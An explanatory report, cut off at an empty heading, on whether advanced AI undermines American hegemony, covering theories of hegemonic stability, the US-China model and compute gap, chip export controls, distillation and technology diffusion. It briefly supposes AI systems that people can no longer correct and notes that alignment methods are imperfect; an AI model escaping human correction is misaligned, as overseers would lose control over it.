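# Does advanced AI destabilise American hegemony and the world order, and who gains control over the future?

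## What are American hegemony and the world order, and what would it mean to destabilise them?

American hegemony is the leading position the United States has held in international politics since the end of the Second World War. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules by which states deal with one another, and whose leadership enough of them accept for the rules to hold. The world order consists of those rules and the institutions and alliances around them. American governments took the lead in building much of the present order in the years after 1945. A handful of American companies now build the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with Chinese developers some months behind. Many people expect AI to change how rich and how well armed a state can become, but they disagree about whether it will prop up American leadership, end it, or move power away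 from governments altogether.

The word "hegemony" comes from the Greek for political leadership. *The Political Economy of International Relations* (Gilpin, 1987) notes that some writers consider it pejorative and prefer "leadership". Scholars differ over how much of hegemony is strength and how much is consent. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) defines a hegemonic system as one in which a single state has a predominance of power. *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (Keohane, 2016) describes hegemony as "the ability to make and enforce the rules", which a state can lose while it is still the strongest. The difference matters because AI could add to American strength at a time when other countries are less willing to follow.

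American hegemony has several parts. American armed forces can operate almost anywhere because the United States dominates the seas, airspace and outer space that all countries use. Allies in Europe and Asia fight alongside the United States and depend on it for weapons and spare parts. The dollar is the world's main currency for reserves and payments. American companies supply much of the technology that other economies run on. The United States has also had disproportionate influence in the bodies that set international rules, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

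Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, distinguishes capabilities, which are easy to count, from structural power, which is not. A government can use capabilities such as troops and aid immediately, but troops in one region are not available in another. Structural power comes from controlling the centre of a network that others need, such as the payments system or the supply chain for advanced chips. The state at the centre sees information that passes through the network (the "panopticon" effect) and can cut others off (the "chokepoint" effect). It can cut off one country and still threaten to do the same to others. But this power lasts only while the network's members think that belonging is worth the risk.

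### Three theories about dominant states

Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and stable world economy is most likely when one state dominates. The economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed it in the 1970s from two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. They contrasted these with the years between the world wars, when the world economy became less open because Britain was no longer able to lead it and the United States was unwilling to.

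In Kindleberger's version, economic stability is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they help to provide it. A small or middling country knows that its own contribution will hardly affect whether the world gets stability, so it leaves the task to others. If all countries are small or middling, they all reason this way and provide too little stability. Only a dominant state has both the means and the motive to provide it alone. In Webb and Krasner's account, it does so by keeping its market open during recessions, supplying the international currency, lending in crises and investing in poorer regions.

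Gilpin and Krasner accepted this and added security as a motive. Trade may make every country richer but benefit some more than others, and a government that fears a rival will give up income to stop the rival gaining more. A hegemon is strong enough not to fear a rival's gains, so it can open its economy. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China fit this version of the theory much better than Kindleberger's.

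All three men thought that the United States had lost its hegemony by the mid-1970s, and they predicted closure and instability. Webb and Krasner later checked these claims and found that American output had fallen from 57.7 per cent of the output of the OECD, a group of industrial democracies, in 1953 to 40.4 per cent in 1970, but was still 39.8 per cent in 1986. World trade meanwhile kept growing faster than the world economy. The prediction may have failed because order can survive the end of hegemony, or because hegemony had not ended and the theorists had extended a postwar trend too far. Reich and Lebow (2017) argue more radically, in *Influence and Hegemony*, that American hegemony, to the extent that it existed at all, was a short-lived postwar phenomenon. If they are right, AI cannot end it, though it could still upset the institutions that outlived it.

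According to hegemonic stability theory, AI that strengthens the United States should make the world order more stable, because the country would be better able to keep its markets open and provide emergency credit. But stability also depends on the leader's willingness to do these things, and AI would not obviously make the United States more willing. If AI strengthens China until neither country is dominant, the theory predicts closed markets and weak crisis management, as in the 1930s.

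Power transition theory is a theory of war that A. F. K. Organski set out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that peace is safest when the satisfied states are clearly stronger, and that war is most likely when a challenger catches up with the leader. This contradicted the common belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. A rising state that likes the existing rules has little reason to fight over them, so parity alone does not bring war. Organski expected the aggressor to come from "a small group of dissatisfied strong countries" and to be the weaker side.

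So an AI boom that widens the American lead should lower the risk of a great war, and one that lets China catch up should raise it, provided that Beijing is still dissatisfied. The theory is less useful for the period when a gap is opening, when a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight early (preventive war). Its evidence is also narrow. Xinru Ma and David Kang pointed out in 2024 that nearly all the cases its users study are European and later than the 1820s. Formal theorists of war also object that if everyone can see the shift coming, the declining state can make concessions step by step, so grievances need never build up to a war.

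Robert Keohane, who gave hegemonic stability theory its name, also wrote the best-known reply to it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he agreed that American power had helped to create the postwar economic rules but denied that the rules must decay when the power does. He analyses "international regimes", the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade. He also distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which interests coincide and nobody has to adjust. Governments cooperate when their policies clash and they change them to suit one another, so quarrels between allies do not prove that cooperation has ended.

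Keohane's explanation inverts a theorem from economics. Ronald Coase had shown that people can bargain their way to an efficient result without any authority over them if the law settles who is liable, everyone is fully informed and there are no transaction costs. World politics meets none of these conditions, and Keohane argues that governments want regimes because they partly make up for what is missing. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a discriminatory deal between two countries became a violation that justified retaliation and affected dealings on many other matters. Standing forums and secretariats make each further agreement easier to reach than the last, and shared standards let governments judge one another's reputations. Regimes are hard to set up but fairly easy to maintain, so they can survive under conditions in which nobody could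 have founded them.

On this view, many existing rules would survive Chinese gains in AI as long as governments still had interests in common. American gains would not by themselves preserve the rules, and Keohane already thought in 1984 that the United States had become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. His argument is less reassuring about advanced AI itself, because international rules for it are few and new, and creating rules is harder than maintaining them. Governments also need to know what their partners are doing and intend to do, but much of the important work is done in secret by companies and armed forces.

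### Four meanings of "destabilise"

People who say that AI will destabilise the world order may mean any of four things:

1. Relative power shifts. One state's share of the world's wealth, arms or technology grows at the expense of another's.
2. War becomes likelier, above all war between great powers.
3. Rules and institutions lose force. Governments break agreements more often, leave organisations or stop listening to them.
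4. States as such lose control, whether to companies, to small groups or to AI systems that people can no longer correct.

One of these can happen without the others. Suppose the United States uses AI to pull far ahead of every other country. Relative power shifts greatly in favour of the existing leader. By Organski's reasoning, a great war becomes less likely once the gap is wide. Rules may still weaken, since a government that can get its way alone has less need of other governments' consent. And if a few companies own the systems that produced the lead, the American government may control less than the country's share of world power suggests.

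If China instead catches up with the United States, relative power shifts again, and Organski would now expect a greater danger of war. Keohane would expect many institutions to continue. Governments might control events as much as before, with two at the top instead of one.

### The order's condition apart from AI

The order was under strain before AI became important to it. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, describes a revived debate among Chinese strategists over whether American decline is irreversible. In *American Power*, Wu (2026) expects the United States to remain the most powerful country overall for the foreseeable future, but as "a first-tier major power" rather than an unrivalled one. The American share of world output passed 30 per cent after the Cold War and fell below 25 per cent in 2008. The dollar's share of foreign currency reserves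 fell from over 70 per cent in the early 2000s to 56 per cent in 2025. Federal debt exceeds $40 trillion, and Wu thinks it is almost politically impossible for either party to deal with it. He expects China to overtake the United States in total output within about a decade. He thinks the United States will then have enough power to protect its interests but not to dictate to other major powers.

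Other Chinese scholars are more cautious. Zheng Yongnian thinks the dollar and the American lead in emerging technologies will make the United States hard to replace (reported in Chen, 2026, *Don’t assume US decline will lead to its fall, warns Chinese scholar*).

Wu's strongest evidence is about consent to American leadership. In Gallup's polling for 2024, 39 per cent approved of American leadership and 32 per cent of Chinese leadership. In a survey of more than 130 countries and regions at the end of 2025, median approval was 31 per cent for the United States and 36 per cent for China. American wealth and military power did not shrink nearly as much in a year. The drop reflects what Washington did, and a later government might win back some of the lost approval. The figures on output and reserves change much more slowly, and the forecasters of the 1970s went wrong by extrapolating trends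 like these.

Drezner, writing from the United States two months before Wu, rates American power more highly. He finds the country still hegemonic in most of the world's networks and calls the move away from the dollar "marginal and slow-motion", whereas Wu expects it to accelerate. China's alternative payments system has 194 direct participants, while SWIFT, the network through which banks exchange payment messages, has more than 11,500 member institutions, though the two counts are not quite comparable. Drezner worries about how Washington uses its position. It once tried to draw as many countries as possible into its networks, but now it uses them to extract concessions from allies as much as from rivals. It demands more than it used to without succeeding more often. The first Trump administration made twelve demands of Iran, eight of them unrelated to nuclear weapons, but the memorandum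 that the second reached in June 2026 fell short even of the 2015 nuclear deal. Allies have begun to think about depending less on American systems, and China is building substitutes. Drezner warns that such networks can be displaced even when they look irreplaceable.

Some Americans are gloomier. In *Will China replace America on the world stage?*, a Brookings podcast episode of July 2026, the historian Robert Kagan said of his country's record, "We blew it". In the essay *Americans Are Losing The Long Game*, Curtis (2026) and Ian Klaus treat even AI as a surface issue. They think the deeper contest is over who offers the more compelling future and can build the institutions and infrastructure for it, and that the United States is hardly competing. This may understate the importance of AI, which could decide who is able to build anything at all, but it is a fair warning that a technological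 lead does not secure other countries' consent to American leadership.

### AI in December 2026

In arguments about AI and world power, compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they supply. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of that work. An intelligence explosion is rapid progress in which AI does the research that improves AI, and each improved AI does that research faster.

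How much AI could change the world order depends heavily on which of these arrives. Systems short of AGI might raise growth and improve weapons over decades, as earlier technologies did. With AGI, a country could add to its skilled workforce by adding compute. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months, which matters little when progress is steady, might matter a great deal because those months could hold years' worth of advances.

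In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. The best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter, are Chinese and some months behind. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and at the leading companies they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. Methods for making them act as their developers intend are still imperfect. The wider economy has changed less. Wu observed in September 2026 that AI had brought no giant leap in productivity and that the returns did not yet match the investment. He added that some Chinese scholars expect the bubble to burst before a mature AI economy takes off, as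 happened with the internet.

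## How large is the American lead in AI, and what does it rest on?

The United States leads China by some months in the quality of its best public AI models and by a factor of five or more in compute. China generates far more electricity, has a larger manufacturing industry, and refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that chip and motor makers need. Since 2022, American administrations have tried to turn the lead in compute into a lasting lead in models by keeping the best chips from China.

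### The gap between the best models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, was American. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months and never by less than four, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model at the time last scored at or below the level of the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

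Later estimates mostly put the American lead at four to eight months. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Digital Today reported that it did about as well across nine benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January, and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the lowest figure, two to three months.

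In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. The Axios headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), overstated the result. Of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot itself published results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

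The most capable American models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3 in tests by the British and American governments, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare ability rather than what an ordinary customer could obtain.

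The press often gives the gap as a percentage, which is much harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 per cent for May and 6 per cent for June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure from the spring was lower. These numbers evidently come from different tests. A percentage gap also shrinks as both countries' models approach full marks, even if the difference in their abilities does not.

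All these estimates leave out the American companies' unreleased models. Chinese companies publish their best work sooner, so the American lead is probably longer when unreleased models are counted, though how much longer depends on what the Chinese companies are holding back.

### Compute, money and people

The lead is widest in compute. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI calculation.) Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, writes that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 per cent.

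The American advantage in compute is about five to one on Segal's figures and seven to one on Kahl's. Segal assigns compute to countries and Kahl assigns it to companies, so an American company's data centre in the Persian Gulf belongs in the American share on Kahl's count but not on a count by location. Chinese companies also rent American chips in South-East Asia, and neither count is likely to include these in China's share. Both figures are estimates, because nobody publishes a full inventory.

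Spending since then gives little sign that the ratio has fallen. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, and cites a projection of more than $2.8 trillion in American spending on AI computing by 2029. Private AI investment in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024, in Segal's figures, to $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest index. Private investment figures somewhat overstate the American lead, because the state funds a larger share of AI development in China.

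The United States and China are much closer in people and research. Segal counts 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones in 2024, and Stanford's next index lists 50 American and 30 Chinese. China produces 41 per cent of the top AI papers. It also trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Part of the American lead therefore depends on researchers trained in China wanting to move to the United States, and on American governments letting them in.

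The lead in compute depends on foreign suppliers too. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Washington has a strong position as long as those countries cooperate, but a war over Taiwan could stop the supply of chips to both the United States and China.

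### Does compute still decide who leads?

A fivefold advantage in compute may not settle who leads in AI, because larger training runs are probably not the only source of better models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of the compute used have usually been too high.

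Epoch AI's data on earlier models fit this. Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released that September, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, roughly a ninetieth as many, and scored six points higher on the index. Some of that improvement in efficiency may have come from copying stronger models. The difference in computation is too large for any plausible error in the estimates to explain.

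Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his earlier point because companies use compute for much more than the final training run. They find better methods by running experiments, and a company with ten times the chips can try many more ideas at once. Some methods also show their full benefit only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that has only enough compute for small runs might discard it. Compute also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many copies of its own models it can use for research.

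Compute still matters, but the advantage it gives is easier to lose than chip counts suggest. Foreign rivals can learn a method from a published paper or from an employee who changes jobs. Once they know that it works, they do not have to repeat all the failed experiments that led to it.

### How Washington restricts chips

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreigners, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The foreign direct product rule extends BIS's controls to goods made in other countries with American technology. It therefore also restricts TSMC from making chips for Chinese customers that Nvidia may not sell them without a licence.

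The policy has changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip. According to Kahl, the reasoning is that selling "good enough" chips would earn American companies money and keep Chinese developers on American standards while the United States kept its edge. Kahl fears that the chips will instead help Chinese companies spread slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines and factories.

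Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* notes that refusing to sell chips also gives Chinese policymakers a reason to build a semiconductor supply chain that needs nothing from abroad. If they succeed, Washington will lose both the Chinese market and its leverage. But Beijing had that aim before 2022, and it would be unlikely to give it up for H200 chips that the next president could cut off.

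Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country. An American rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies and others from getting round the restrictions in this way (BIS, 2026). Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

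"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. The rule adds together data centres that work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites.

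Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. Its effect will depend heavily on enforcement, because the licence requirement applies only to a seller who knows who the final customer is, and Chinese companies have used intermediaries. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

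### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

The best evidence that US chip controls slow Chinese AI developers appeared a week after the new rule. On 26 November The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, that Z.AI had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. The rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the developers affected, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is similarly pessimistic.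 Asian data centres have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests that the operators, at least, expect the rule to be enforced.

Most of these claims are forecasts. The delay to GLM-5.5 had begun before the rule took effect, and one of the unnamed sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against copying. Chinese executives may also have reasons to exaggerate the rule's damage, since doing so might encourage Beijing to help them. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and says its new design lets it match models three or four times the size.

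The Chinese lag was shorter in 2026 than in May 2024, even though the controls began in October 2022. But Chinese developers were never cut off from compute. They could import weaker chips, rent strong ones abroad and train on the answers of American models. The narrowing gap therefore does not establish the Asia Society's conclusion that denying compute fails to preserve a lead. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up entirely. The November rule closes one of those three routes and American companies are trying to close another, so the models that Z.AI and Moonshot release in 2027 will be a much better test of the controls than anything so far.

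The number of Chinese developers makes the policy harder to carry out. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns leading. A compute shortage that ruins one Chinese company need not stop the rest. But these companies share a tenth of the world's compute, so each has little, and a shortage might force them to merge or specialise.

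### Distillation and published research

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which takes far less compute than learning to produce them by trial and error. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

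On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

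The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence for the American view, because blocking distillation would not hold up a flagship model if distillation contributed little. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weakness in hacking also fits the accusation. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects. But Chinese developers might have put less effort into hacking than into coding. Distillation also cannot easily explain how Kimi K3 beat its supposed teacher in front-end coding.

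Chinese developers have also made advances. Chan (2026) describes a Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives. Chan's examples include DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which cuts the computation and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to one another. Z.AI and others have since adopted it. Moonshot has developed a different design that handles texts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at much lower cost. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, so American developers can use them too. Publication helps whichever side is behind, and the side with more compute can apply the methods on a larger scale.

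Smuggling reduces the lead more directly, but nobody can measure well by how much, because there are no accurate records of smuggled chips. Developers have less need to smuggle chips if they can rent the same ones legally in Malaysia. If the November rule works, the reward for smuggling will rise.

### Electricity, minerals and factories

Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and China generated more than twice as much as the United States in 2024. It also builds power stations and transmission lines faster. American companies increasingly struggle to get local consent. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complain of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. A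 rejected company can build in another county or another country, so the votes raise costs and cause delay but don't cap how much companies can build. If the votes push construction abroad, though, more of the compute that America counts as its own will be in other countries.

China has the opposite problem, with plenty of power but too few good chips. Its factories can make AI chips, but without ASML's most advanced machines they make fewer and slower ones. Cheap electricity partly offsets this because developers can run more of the less efficient chips, but they are still limited by how many they can get.

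Each country can also hurt the other by withholding materials or tools. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, robots and weapons, and produces nearly all the gallium, which is used in radar and some chips. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks. Washington then cut off sales of chip-design software to China. It restored them in July, after the two governments had agreed that rare earths would flow again. The episode showed that China, too, has chokepoints in Drezner's sense. The American one is probably more durable, because other countries have rare-earth ores and could build refineries in some years at a higher price, whereas no country has yet matched ASML and TSMC.

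China's largest advantage is in manufacturing. It leads in robots by Stanford's count, and Brookings finds it ahead in physical AI (AI in machines that act in the world), while the United States leads in software. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. Chinese companies give their models away, manufacturers build them into products, and the models also win influence abroad. A six-month lag in chatbots may not matter much to a country that uses AI mainly in factories.

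### Is China racing for AGI?

Which measure of the American lead matters most depends on what China wants AI for. If China is trying to reach AGI before the United States, its lag in frontier models matters most. If it mainly wants better factories and hospitals, it could consider itself successful while staying half a year behind.

*Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that none is enough alone. It describes China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

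Other researchers disagree sharply about whether China is pursuing AGI, often when interpreting the same documents. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that AGI is part of the Chinese state's plan for modernisation. It cites local AGI programmes in Beijing and elsewhere since 2020 and the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025. It argues that the leadership wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI in the economy, and expects each to help the other. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than to achieve AGI.

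Part of the disagreement is about translation, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The newsletter High Capacity finds that Beijing city's measures to promote it discuss the same support for compute, data and applications as any other AI policy, and don't mention a radical transformation of society. Counting official references to "AGI" therefore proves little about China's intent, and the scientific literature is better evidence. *China's Embodied AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is part of a body of work that takes seriously China's claim to be working towards AGI, and CSET's reviews of Chinese papers support that claim.

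Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and other heads of private Chinese AI companies talk about pursuing AGI openly and often, and much less ambiguously than officials do. Some do not expect to reach it by the American route. An essay in American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought, "embodied AI", whose members doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and look instead to robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. The idea appears in the current Five-Year Plan. If this school is right, China's factories would be an advantage in the race for AGI, and the compute gap would overstate the American lead.

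Spending suggests that Beijing has not yet made AGI its overriding goal. Chinese companies spend far less than the $650 billion a year that the four American giants spend, though a shortage of chips would limit their spending whatever their aims. Most likely, several Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, and the state supports them without giving it the same priority. That could change quickly if the government came to believe that AGI was near. The companies already have the researchers and most of the methods, and China has plenty of electricity, so the government would mainly have to find them chips.

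## Does leading in a new technology make a country dominant?

Leading in a new technology has often failed to make a country dominant. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914 and Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but neither overtook the United States in productivity. Some scholars still think countries rise mainly by inventing and monopolising a new industry, which would make the American lead in frontier models a great advantage. Others think countries rise mainly by using new technology widely, whoever invented it. In that case, the American lead would matter much less than how widely ordinary firms use AI.

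### Invention or adoption

The older explanation is that a country becomes dominant by leading in new industries. Its firms invent something that creates a fast-growing industry, as British firms did in cotton textiles, and keep most of that industry to themselves for some decades. They earn profits that foreign firms cannot, and the state taxes those profits to pay for its armed forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Drezner's summary, in which a great power becomes a hegemon through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

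Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a new technology through their own economies, which he calls diffusion, rather than by inventing it first. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. He argues that no single industry is large enough to change a country's rank, and that national productivity rises only after thousands of firms have rebuilt their work around the technology, which takes decades. By then, foreigners have learned how the invention works and the inventor has lost its monopoly. The country with the most people who can fit the technology to everyday uses gains the most. Ding calls the schools and courses that train these people "skill infrastructure".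 In Britain's industrial revolution these were mechanics' institutes with night lectures, and in the computer age they were computer science degrees.

The two explanations disagree about the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes by the end of that period, and German universities had many of the best chemists. The United States still became the most productive economy, although the explanation based on leading industries would predict Germany. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry estimates that in 1913 an American factory worker produced about twice as much as a British one, and a German worker only about a fifth more.

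Ding's explanation is machine tools, which cut metal parts. American factories used them to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and sewing machines and later for bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried the methods from one industry to the next. In a debate on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note that even in chemistry, the United States gained more by using basic processes in many industries than Germany did by inventing them (Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*).

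The case fits Ding's theory well but does not prove it. The United States also had nearly 50% more people than Germany, and its land, coal and ore were cheap. Its labour was scarce and expensive, which gave factory owners a strong reason to buy machines regardless of what the colleges taught.

Japan is a cleaner test because it had the leading industries and still did not overtake the United States. David Kang replies that Japan had too few people to do so. He also blames Japanese governments for avoiding reform, which left annual growth at 0.97 per cent between 1990 and 2019. China has four times the American population, so in Kang's view it can match total American output with only a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that Japan came close, reaching about 71 per cent of American output in the early 1990s and 85 per cent of American output per person. China's total output is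 now around 65 per cent of America's, and it is much further behind in efficiency. Ding adds that a large population needs welfare and policing, which leaves less money for power abroad. Kang's arithmetic is right for total output, and a country with enough total output can build a large navy. But he gives no reason to think that China could spend as large a share of its output on foreign policy as the United States can.

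Ding claims less for his theory than some of his readers do. On a podcast of ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that the book explains how Britain came to lead in productivity, assuming technology was the driving force, and doesn't try to explain everything about Britain's rise. A country can be very productive and still have little power, as Switzerland does.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

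If dominance comes from leading new industries, the important measures are frontier models, chips and elite researchers. A lead of some months in models is a weak monopoly, but the American position in chips is stronger, so by this reasoning export controls make sense. The American position in talent is less secure. About 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners*.

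Ding thinks papers and patents matter less than how many ordinary firms have staff who can use AI. A country could do very well with another country's open-weight models. In 2024 he judged the United States "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". The writer Sebastian Mallaby similarly says in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on who puts AI to work across the economy.

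Both explanations therefore favoured the United States when Ding wrote, so an American success in the 2030s would not show which of them was right. But believers in leading industries worry that China will copy the models or replace the chips, while Ding's explanation gives reason to worry that American firms will use the models too little.

Drezner raises two objections to Ding's theory. The first is that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only afterwards, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. This objection is now weaker for AI, which already writes software, proves theorems and helps to design drugs. The second is that if the benefits of such a technology take decades to arrive, the next change of leadership is already under way and governments can do little about it within a term of office.

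AI might not take decades to spread, though. Wei and Solingen ask whether it differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and can drive its own spread. Engineers took about forty years to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors, but AI agents can already do part of the work of fitting AI to a business. If they come to do most of it, a country will need fewer trained people and more compute, and the owners of the best models will gain far more than Ding's theory predicts. Whether agents will do most of this work is probably the most important uncertainty in applying his theory to AI.

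### Who uses AI more?

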